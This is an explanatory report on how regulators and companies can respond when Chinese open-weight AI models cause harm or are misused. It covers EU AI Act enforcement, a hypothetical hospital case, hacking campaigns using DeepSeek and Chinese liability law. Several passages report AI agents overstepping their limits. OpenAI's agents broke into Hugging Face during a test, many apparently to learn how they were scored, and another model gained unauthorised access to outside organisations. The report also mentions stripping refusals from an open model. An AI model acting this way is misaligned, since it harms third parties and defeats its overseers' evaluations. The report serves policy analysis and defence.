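The Commission's first power, under Article 91, is to request a provider's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. Either the provider or its representative must reply.

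The Commission can then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model and any level of access that the provider's own staff have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider cannot see how they are testing its model.

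If the answers or tests reveal a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it needs evidence of an apparent breach of the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

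Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine for failing to answer a request, refusing access to the model or ignoring a requested measure. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Commission therefore does not have to prove that a model was dangerous before fining a company for refusing to answer.

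Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and court cases extend it further. Once the fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

Courts in EU countries have to enforce the Commission's fines, but Chinese courts do not, so the fines will matter more to Chinese developers with European assets. Alibaba, for example, has both property and customers to lose in Europe. It runs data centres in Germany, and Huxiu reports that the German engineering group Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. A lab that only publishes weights may have no European property or customers.

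In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough. The Commission also has limited staff, with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

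### The first requests, August 2026

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include incident reporting. The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some concerned the safety of advanced models, while those about copyright and transparency went particularly to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published summaries of their training data.

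The requests followed a summer of incidents with American models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of one incident, the Hugging Face break-in, from a company blog post. On 11 September, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get "their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

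The AI Office questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that are not yet on the market. But the European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. The answer will also determine whether Chinese labs must report to Europe when an agent escapes during internal testing.

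The inquiries were still in progress in late November, when Uuk (2026) summarised them in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### Whether Chinese developers are taking part

It is not publicly known whether any Chinese developer received a request. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies when she announced the requests to Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and the Euronews report names only the two American ones. The AI Office probably included at least one Chinese lab, since there were more than 30 recipients and it was pursuing companies that had not joined its talks, but this is an inference.

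The AI Act does not create a public register of authorised representatives. A representative has to give the AI Office a copy of its mandate only on request, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. DeepSeek hired the Vienna firm Prighter as its GDPR representative. Mätzler, its founder, writes that Prighter also represents providers of general-purpose models, but he does not name them. A hospital or journalist who wants to know whether DeepSeek has a representative under the AI Act would have to ask the company, Prighter or the AI Office.

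The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines for reporting incidents, and Meta refused to sign. Providers can join or leave at any time, so the list does not rule out a later Chinese signature.

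The August 2026 news coverage about Chinese labs not signing a code concerned a separate one on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed. Huxiu reports that none of China's model developers had signed it and that Lenovo, a computer maker, was the only Chinese-owned signatory mentioned by name. Meta signed the labelling code after refusing the Code of Practice, so a company's position on one is a poor guide to its position on the other.

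Huxiu suggests that Beijing might restrict the export of advanced models if Chinese developers sign European codes and promote their open weights in Europe, but that developers who stay out face closer scrutiny there. This explanation is plausible, but Huxiu cites no statement from a developer to support it.

### What not signing changes

A provider that does not sign the Code must still obey the Act and show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about them.

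For incident reporting, the main practical difference between signatories and other providers is the deadline. A signatory that reports a death after three weeks has broken a specific commitment. A provider outside the Code must report "without undue delay" and could argue that three weeks was reasonable because it had to translate medical records or trace which company modified its model. The Commission could cite the Code's ten days as a reasonable standard, but it would have to justify applying that standard to a provider that hadn't signed the Code.

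### The hospital in Porto under the AI Act

Suppose a Chinese lab publishes the weights of a new model in autumn 2026 under a free licence that allows use in Europe. Training took 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. A Portuguese software company trains the model further on a million medical letters and sells the result to a hospital in Porto. There, the model writes a discharge letter that leaves out the reduced dose of a patient's blood thinner, and the patient dies.

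The lab is the model's provider. It should have notified the Commission about the model and appointed a representative before releasing it, because the open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the Portuguese company becomes the model's provider only if its further training used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the letters average 1,000 tokens and the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, the further training took about 6 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/11,000 of the limit. The company is therefore a "downstream provider" under the Act, responsible for its own product but not for the model inside it.

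The hospital would tell its health regulator and the company, but the AI Act does not yet require it to. The company's duty to report depends on whether its software counts as a medical device. If it does, EU medical device law already requires the company to report a death within ten days. If not, the company may have no duty under the AI Act even after 2027, because software that only drafts letters may not be high-risk.

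Once the lab knows its model was involved, it has to report to the AI Office within ten days if it has signed the Code, and without undue delay if it has not. It may not find out by itself, since it has no logs from Porto. Signatories to the Code are therefore expected to watch news reports and incident databases, and to tell companies that build on their models how to report problems. The lab might also reply that the Portuguese company's training, not its own model, caused the omission. The Act covers indirect causes, but someone would have to compare the original and modified versions to find out where the omission came from.

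If the lab does not report the death to the AI Office, nobody else has a duty under the Act to do so. The Portuguese company can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) if it believes the lab broke the rules, and the Commission has a separate tool for complaints from the public. The AI Office could then send the lab a request for information. It could also download the weights and start testing them without waiting for a reply, which it could not do with a hosted model. It would still lack the training data, the lab's own test results and any list of other hospitals with the same problem.

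The Commission's next step would depend on the test results. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if its evaluation raises serious concern about a risk at EU level. One death would be unlikely to raise that concern, but the same omission in letters from several countries might. The Commission can request a withdrawal or recall without meeting this condition, but only if the request is necessary and appropriate.

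If the lab ignored such a request, the Commission could fine it, with a maximum of at least €15 million, but would then have to look for assets in Europe to collect the money. Even if the lab complied, a recall would achieve little because it would not remove the copies that others had already downloaded. Article 93 applies to providers, so it gives the Commission no direct power to make a model hub delete the files. The Commission or a national authority could report the files to the hub as illegal content, as Berlin did with the DeepSeek app, but the hub could refuse to remove them.

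The Portuguese authorities would probably contain the harm faster. If the software is a medical device, they can order the company, which has staff and assets in Portugal, to correct or withdraw it. Their order would not cover a different product based on the same weights that a hospital in Lyon had bought.

### California and South Korea

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

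The threshold of more than 50 people killed or badly injured is part of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. The threshold is lower for other incidents. For example, a developer must report a loss of control over its model, or the theft of its weights, if the incident results in one death or injury. The missing dose in Porto would fit neither category. SB 53 does not exempt foreign developers, but it does not require them to appoint a representative in California. Large developers that fail to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which would be hard to collect from a company with no American assets.

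South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, does require some foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative. A company without a Korean address must name one if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (around $700 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least one million Korean users a day. A lab that only publishes weights could fall below all three thresholds, even if Korean firms had built its model into popular products.

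The Korean law requires developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations to set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents and to give the science ministry the results of their safety work. Unlike the EU's Code, it sets no deadlines for reporting individual incidents. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

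## DeepSeek models used by hackers, and what can be done once weights are public

The hospital in Porto would want the provider to know that its model had failed, but a hacker who uses a model to break into computers wants to hide the misuse from the provider. The provider then has to detect it or hear about it from someone who investigated the attack. In the summer of 2026, two groups of security researchers reported that hackers were using DeepSeek's models.

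DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service and as downloadable weights, so what it can do about a hacker depends on which one the hacker used.

### An attacker on DeepSeek's own servers

On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker based in Zhuhai, in southern China. The attacker connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent program and sent it instructions over Telegram. In a session in early May, the agent searched the internet for systems with a known weakness, fetched published attack code and tried to use it. When those targets proved unpromising, it switched to a popular program for automating office work. It found about 25,000 copies exposed online in China, checked a small sample and identified three as vulnerable versions.

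None of these automated break-ins succeeded, but the attacker manually stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* that the automated and manual attacks together targeted over 460 systems in three countries, including China and Malaysia. Unit 42 attributes the confirmed thefts to the manual work, though the headline could suggest that DeepSeek's model carried them out.

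The evidence is unusually good because the agent, when asked to share files, mistakenly exposed the attacker's whole home directory to the internet, including settings, access keys and logs. The settings show that the agent connected directly to DeepSeek's servers, so the attacker was using DeepSeek's hosted service. The record is still incomplete because the attacker had emptied some folders and deleted a list of further targets. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks, and this is a reason to be cautious about its judgement that the automated attacks failed only narrowly.

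DeepSeek was therefore in a position to stop this attacker. Unit 42 thinks the attacker probably chose DeepSeek because its safety controls were minimal. Neither Unit 42's report nor Poireault's article includes a reply from DeepSeek or any sign that it closed the account.

### What OpenAI did about the same attacker

The attacker had also set up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and routed it through another company's servers to make it harder to trace. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that violated its policies. When the attempts continued, its systems flagged and disabled an account that it believes belonged to the campaign, before Unit 42 had shared any findings.

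OpenAI's safeguards may have allowed some of the attacker's requests. Unit 42 noticed that the folders in which Codex had full access matched the attacker's successful campaigns. It recovered no Codex conversations, because the attacker had limited what the tool stored. OpenAI probably has records of the requests, but outsiders cannot check them.

Unit 42 describes how OpenAI detected the misuse and closed the account, but mentions no warning from OpenAI to the organisations under attack. Warning them is harder than closing an account, because a provider may see a request for attack code without learning whose computer the code is for. When the requests include a target's address, the provider may be the only party that knows about the attack before the damage is done, and a quick warning could help the victim more than closing the account.

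Both companies could see the attacker's requests, so publishing its weights did not prevent DeepSeek from responding in this case. If DeepSeek had closed the account, the attacker could have switched to a downloaded copy, but would have needed to find and pay for computers powerful enough to run it. That might have deterred an opportunist working alone, but it would hardly have hindered a state.

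### The doubling of attacks by state-affiliated groups

Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated Chinese groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and writing malware, according to the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said these hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly capable, cheap to run and weakly restricted. They choose it even over Moonshot's more capable Kimi K3, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). They also use ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, when those suit the task better, according to BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026).

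AI plausibly caused part of the doubling in attacks, because searching for targets and adapting known attack code take a lot of time and language models do both well. But the groups may also have received more staff or new orders from the state, and TeamT5 may have become better at spotting their attacks, so the doubling does not show how much DeepSeek contributed. The number of systems they broke into may not have doubled either.

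It is also unclear whether these groups used DeepSeek's servers or their own copies. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, let alone where it ran. Bloomberg reports that hackers like DeepSeek partly because they can customise it, which suggests they may have downloaded the weights. But the attacker in Zhuhai had customised an agent in several ways while using the hosted service.

### Attacks in Taiwan and South Korea

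Sometimes investigators cannot tell which company to contact. In early July 2026, an attacker used up to eight AI agents over four days to break into Taiwanese government systems, taking over at least 85 accounts and obtaining more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream investigated but could not determine which model the agents used. In the opinion article *Dark models*, Kang Lee (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that attacks with Chinese models are harder to trace and stop because the models' developers do not report criminal use. That seems right about tracing, but a provider that publishes no reports could still be closing accounts without outsiders knowing.

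A series of break-ins at South Korean banks began to emerge on 30 September. By mid-October, the attacks had affected 16 financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records, according to Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. The American security firm CrowdStrike said the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool for automated security testing, with three models: DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. CrowdStrike considered the attacker possibly Chinese-speaking and financially motivated, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*.

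A model's name does not show where it ran. DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) both host models and publish weights, so the attacker could have used either route. South Korean financial authorities had found 33 internet addresses linked to the attacks, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). If the attacker used the hosted services, the companies could search their logs for those addresses and for requests made at the time of each break-in. If the attacker used downloaded copies, the companies would have no logs of the attack. South Korea's privacy regulator obtained DeepSeek's cooperation in 2025, so South Korean police might at least get an answer.

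### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model hub Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's investigation led it to a Chinese open-weight model.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the agents got in through a malicious dataset that made one of the company's servers run the attacker's code. The agents then gained wider access, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's system for sorting security alerts, which uses language models, flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. The agents had reached some internal datasets, but staff found no evidence of tampering with the public models, which other organisations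 would have downloaded.

Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, and later that month contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report, according to Fortune (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluator METR (2026), found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. So OpenAI had suitable controls but was not relying on them for its own test, and Hugging Face detected the attack and made it public first.

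Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what had happened. It first sent them to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The analysis would normally take days but was finished in hours, and none of the stolen credentials in the logs left the company's systems.

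This episode became an argument for Chinese AI. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) calls GLM-5.2 the "unlikely rescuer". Wei, a former correspondent for Chinese state television, is right that the hosted models were unhelpful. But Hugging Face's own alert system found the intrusion, and its staff closed the weakness and removed the attacker. GLM-5.2 helped them work out which credentials the agents had touched and which activity was a decoy, but Hugging Face does not credit it with stopping the attack. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and passed its complaint to the providers.

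Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself, without asking anyone's permission, and an equally capable American open-weight model would have worked just as well. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it.

### Model hubs and cloud hosts

If researchers found that a published model was unusually useful to hackers, people would probably turn first to the hub that distributes it, such as Hugging Face, which can delete the files or limit who may download them. This would keep the model from casual newcomers, and would work best in the first hours after release or against a little-known version with its safeguards removed.

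Deleting a model from a hub does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. If 1% of a month's 3 million downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b left a lasting copy, 30,000 copies would remain after deletion, and any of their owners could upload the model elsewhere under a new name. The European Commission can request a recall, but that would not retrieve those copies either. Deletion also hinders investigators, who need the original files to find out what went wrong. A hub could reduce this problem by withdrawing the model from the public and keeping a copy for researchers.

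A cloud host can sometimes do more than a hub, because large models need expensive computers that many attackers would have to rent. A company that offers an open-weight model as a ready-made service receives the prompts, so it can refuse requests and close accounts much as OpenAI did. A company that only rents out machines normally does not see the prompts, but it may notice a customer's machines scanning thousands of strangers' systems. It can then shut down the customer's machines and preserve the evidence.

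Neither the provider nor regulators can reach a model on the attacker's own hardware. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes a Chinese military project that planned to use four Chinese companies' models on a network with no internet connection. Nobody outside such a network can switch the models off, update them or watch how people use them.

### Deployers and security teams

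A firm that uses an open-weight model in its own product can stop using it, restrict what it may do, or install a corrected version. These steps protect the firm and its customers from faults in the model, but they don't stop a hacker running a separate copy.

Security teams at likely targets can do the most against hackers, because their defences work whichever model an attacker uses and wherever it runs. In Unit 42's case, the first automated attack failed because the target lacked a setting that the attack needed. The second failed because the forms it tried to exploit required a login. These precautions are ordinary but far from universal. Park reports that South Korean regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed.

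AI makes such weaknesses more dangerous by giving defenders less time to fix them. Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target-selection work in minutes. A bank can pay people to watch its systems overnight, while a small clinic may not install an urgent update until its IT contractor next visits.

Police can also target the infrastructure that supports an attack. On 26 August 2026, the US Justice Department seized web domains behind a scanning platform and a relay service that a Chinese contractor had built, as Kang Lee recounts. Hackers who run their own models still need ways to reach their targets and hide their location, which investigators can sometimes disrupt. But this can take a long time, and the contractor had been operating since May 2018.

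### The provider's next release

A provider that has published a model can still make the next one less useful to hackers. It can train the new model to refuse more requests, or limit its hacking ability before releasing it, as Moonshot decided to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Refusals are a weak protection once the weights are public. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises a US assessment of Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own. For an estimated $4,400, the assessors reduced its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. A criminal gang could easily afford that, so limiting the model's capabilities would be more useful than instructing it to refuse.

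The old version also remains available. It might matter less as defenders patch the weaknesses it can exploit and better models appear. But if hackers prefer DeepSeek to the more capable Kimi K3, as TeamT5 reported, they do not always need the best model. A safer new release may therefore have little effect on hackers who are satisfied with the old version.

### How widely American companies use Chinese models

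The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November 2026 about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. By their figures, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading hub over the previous year. Downloads measure use imperfectly, since one engineer may download a model repeatedly and a company may download it once to serve millions of people. But according to The News, another congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that Chinese models dominated usage rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models.

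The committees' three case studies show what the models are used for. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had spent at least $5,000 on computing for each of 25 Chinese model families. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but estimated that replacing one that was built into a larger system could take up to six months. A company in that position could not respond to a serious fault simply by switching to another model.

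Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. IANS reports that the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Until then, someone who found a fault in Moonshot's model would have had no obvious reason to warn Cursor's customers.

Such use is hard to track because it leaves few business records. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer and had no contract with one, so an official who looked only at spending would have found nothing. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that companies can adapt and rename a model before passing it into other products. This makes a model harder to find than physical equipment such as a Huawei radio on a mobile phone mast.

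### Inventories and the sharing of threats

The committees' 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. In Porto, the hospital could use the list to see which lab's model was writing its discharge letters, and a health regulator could use similar lists to find other hospitals at risk. Buyers would still need a way to check that suppliers had listed everything, and hackers would not list the models in their tools.

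Sharing information about threats is more relevant to them, and the committees devote another group of recommendations to it. Unit 42, for example, shared its findings with OpenAI and with the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, so that they could protect their customers. Such sharing can help targets block an attack even when the model's developer does not reply. It is less useful if investigators cannot recover the attacker's methods. In this case, Unit 42 learned them largely from the agent's mistake.

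The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, which could reduce the government's exposure to hidden faults. They propose more American open-weight models as well, which might give companies a supplier within reach of American courts. Neither measure would take Chinese models away from a hacker in Zhuhai, and American developers could not recall their own weights once released.

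Both committee chairmen are Republicans, and their language is openly hostile to China. The announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), is subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". When the inquiry began, the chairmen objected in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) to companies building on "Chinese Communist AI models". Chinese experts called the inquiry politically driven in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), though the Chinese state owns that newspaper.

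The politics matter more for some findings than for others. The figures on Airbnb and DoorDash come largely from the companies themselves, which had little reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese models. The claim that Beijing distributes open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent requires a judgement about its motives. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, shares the committees' view of that strategy. But the committees acknowledge that American companies also choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and good. In the ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

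### Whether resilience matters more than provider duties

One argument for leaving weights open is that they help people who defend computer systems. Defenders need to examine real attacks, often with confidential data in the logs, and at Hugging Face the hosted models refused to help when they were most needed. A closed provider can also change its rules or withdraw its service during an emergency, while a model on the defender's own servers keeps working. Smaller organisations that could never train such a model can run one for the price of the hardware.

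Restricting open models might also do little to stop attackers. The attacker in the South Korean bank case used Grok as well as Chinese models, and the Hugging Face agents came from a closed provider. A state with its own developers will have capable models whatever foreign regulators decide. New duties on providers don't bind anyone who already has a copy of a model, but fixing a vulnerability stops anyone from exploiting it. On this view, governments should focus on security updates, better logins and faster detection, and treat the misuse of any particular model as inevitable.

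This argument is persuasive for models that are already public, because little else can be done about them, but it is weaker for the next release. Open weights help attackers as well as defenders, and an attacker can search thousands of organisations for one that has not repaired its systems. Hugging Face had skilled staff and powerful computers ready when the agents arrived. Most of the hospitals and town councils that hackers attack have neither, and free access to GLM-5.2 would not supply the staff. Hosted providers could also solve part of the defenders' problem by giving vetted security teams less restricted access, although the teams would still have to send confidential logs to another company.

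Resilience does not make duties on hosted services pointless either. Closing an account takes a provider very little effort. A determined attacker may move to another model, but the closure takes time and money from someone who had chosen the easiest option. The evidence so far does not show how often hackers would switch to downloaded weights, since investigators established where DeepSeek's model ran in only one of the four attacks or campaigns, the Zhuhai case. The automated attacks in that case were aimed at systems in China, so the Chinese authorities, who can compel DeepSeek to act, had their own reason to want the account closed.

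## China's own incident and liability rules

If DeepSeek noticed the attacker in Zhuhai, Chinese law probably required it to act. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to take action against customers who use it for illegal activities, and to report them. Chinese AI companies therefore have incident duties at home, where officials can visit their offices. But most of these rules are meant to protect people, data and networks inside China, and only a few can help a victim abroad.

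### The 2023 rules on generative AI

Under Article 14 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated in AGORA), a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and spreading it, delete it, correct the model (for example by further training) and report to the authorities. If the provider discovers a customer using the service illegally, it must warn the customer or restrict, suspend or end the service, and must also keep the records and report the matter.

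These duties can begin before anyone is harmed, unlike most reporting duties under the EU's AI Act. But they depend on the provider discovering the problem, and the regulation sets no deadline in hours or days.

The duties also depend on what counts as illegal content. Article 4 lists content that incites the overthrow of the state, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent or obscene, along with false and harmful information. A chatbot that called for the overthrow of the Communist Party would clearly trigger the duties, but a discharge letter that left out a reduced dose would trigger them only if officials treated the omission as false and harmful information.

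The main obstacle for victims abroad is Article 2, which the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) quotes as covering services "to the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China". Companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt. DeepSeek must follow the rules for its chatbot in China, but a Portuguese hospital that connects to its servers is not part of the public in China. A lab that published weights and ran no service in China could fall outside the regulation.

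Foreign customers may still benefit indirectly. If a lab uses one model for everyone and corrects it because of a complaint in Shanghai, the hospital in Porto gets the correction too, unless the lab runs a separate version for customers abroad.

Under Article 20, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, can also have technical measures taken against a foreign service that breaks China's rules. In practice, this means blocking the service. Italy's privacy regulator did not take that step against DeepSeek.

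### Four hours to report a cybersecurity incident

The CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They cover all network operators in China, domestic and foreign, according to Morgan Lewis' *China issues new cybersecurity incident reporting framework* (2025). Mondaq's *China releases final measures on cybersecurity incident reporting* says that network operators are the owners and administrators of networks and the companies that provide services over them. The rules therefore cover an AI lab with servers in Hangzhou.

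The rules sort incidents into four levels, and operators must report those at the second-lowest level or above, such as a leak of more than one million citizens' personal information. Most companies have four hours to tell the CAC's provincial office. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the department in charge of their sector and the police, according to Mayer Brown's *China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures come into effect* (2025). Central government bodies have two hours, and any operator that suspects a crime must also tell the local police, according to DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (2025). A fuller report follows later. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* reports a one-hour deadline for every operator, but the law firms' summaries agree on four hours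 for ordinary companies.

China's four-hour reporting deadline is far shorter than the five days that the EU's Code of Practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. But if a Chinese lab's agent broke into an Australian government website, as OpenAI's did, the lab would probably not have to report it under China's rules, because they require operators to report incidents on their own networks and the damaged network would be in Australia.

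The rules also define an incident by harm to networks, systems or the data in them. A dangerous letter written by a model does not obviously fit that definition if every server is working normally. The theft of a lab's unpublished weights would fit much better.

China amended its Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, adding the law's first article on AI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the new Article 20 commits the government to supporting AI research, data and computing power, to improving ethics guidelines, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article gives regulators a basis for later rules but does not itself require developers to report or repair anything.

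### When a Chinese court would hold a provider liable

China has no general AI law. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court (2026) published 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the articles tell courts how to apply existing law and do not create new law, though they carry considerable authority in practice.

Under Article 3, a victim normally has to prove fault, which means showing that the defendant was careless or acted deliberately. Judges consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed, what the developer did to prevent harm and what else was technically possible. They also consider whether the user could foresee and control the damage. According to Zhao, the court wanted to avoid excessive liability that could discourage innovation while the industry is young.

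Sun Haoliang (2026), a law professor writing in the newspaper *Legal Daily*, explains that self-driving cars and other AI products with a physical form instead come under product liability. The victim must prove a defect, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Sun's example is cars, but household robots would presumably be covered too. If a hospital robot gave a patient the wrong dose, the family might therefore have an easier case than if a language model wrote the wrong dose in a letter.

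A Chinese court has applied the fault rule to a chatbot. In June 2025, a user asked about university admissions and got the wrong address for a campus. The chatbot insisted that the address was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, so the user sued. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed, according to Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* adds that the court did not treat the promise as binding on the company, because users cannot reasonably rely on such output.

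A court did hold the provider liable in another case, after its AI invented criminal accusations, according to People's Court Daily (2026), the court system's newspaper. Article 7 of the guidance now covers harm to reputation or privacy. A victim sends the provider a notice with preliminary evidence and proof of identity, and the provider becomes liable if it does not promptly stop generating the content. This gives victims a quick way to request containment, but the article does not cover deaths or injuries.

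Article 8 gives victims of fake nudes a stronger remedy. A person who can show that waiting would cause irreparable harm may ask a court to order the behaviour stopped (Beijing News, 2026). Such an order would have been more useful to the New Jersey teenager who sued ClothOff if its alleged operators had been in China instead of Belarus.

Beijing News considers the evidence rules as important as the liability rules, since the company usually holds the logs and the victim has no evidence. If a company refuses without good reason to produce evidence it controls, the judge may accept the other side's claims about it. A family suing over a missing dose could use this rule to obtain the lab's test results.

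### Protection for open-source developers

Under the guidance, a court may find developers not liable if they offer code modules free under an open-source licence and publicly explain the modules' functions and safety risks, according to another *People's Court Daily* article. Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University, told Guangming Online (2026) that this protection covers projects that third parties misuse.

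The scope of the protection is unclear. The guidance places it among the articles on intellectual property, so it may not apply to injuries. It also refers to code modules, which may not include a model's weights, since these are numbers produced by training. Judges "may" apply it, so they can refuse. If they applied it broadly, a lab could publish a model that is good at hacking, add an honest warning and avoid paying the victims. This would reward disclosure, which helps deployers, but would give labs little financial reason to limit a model's abilities before release.

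### Whether a foreign victim could sue in China

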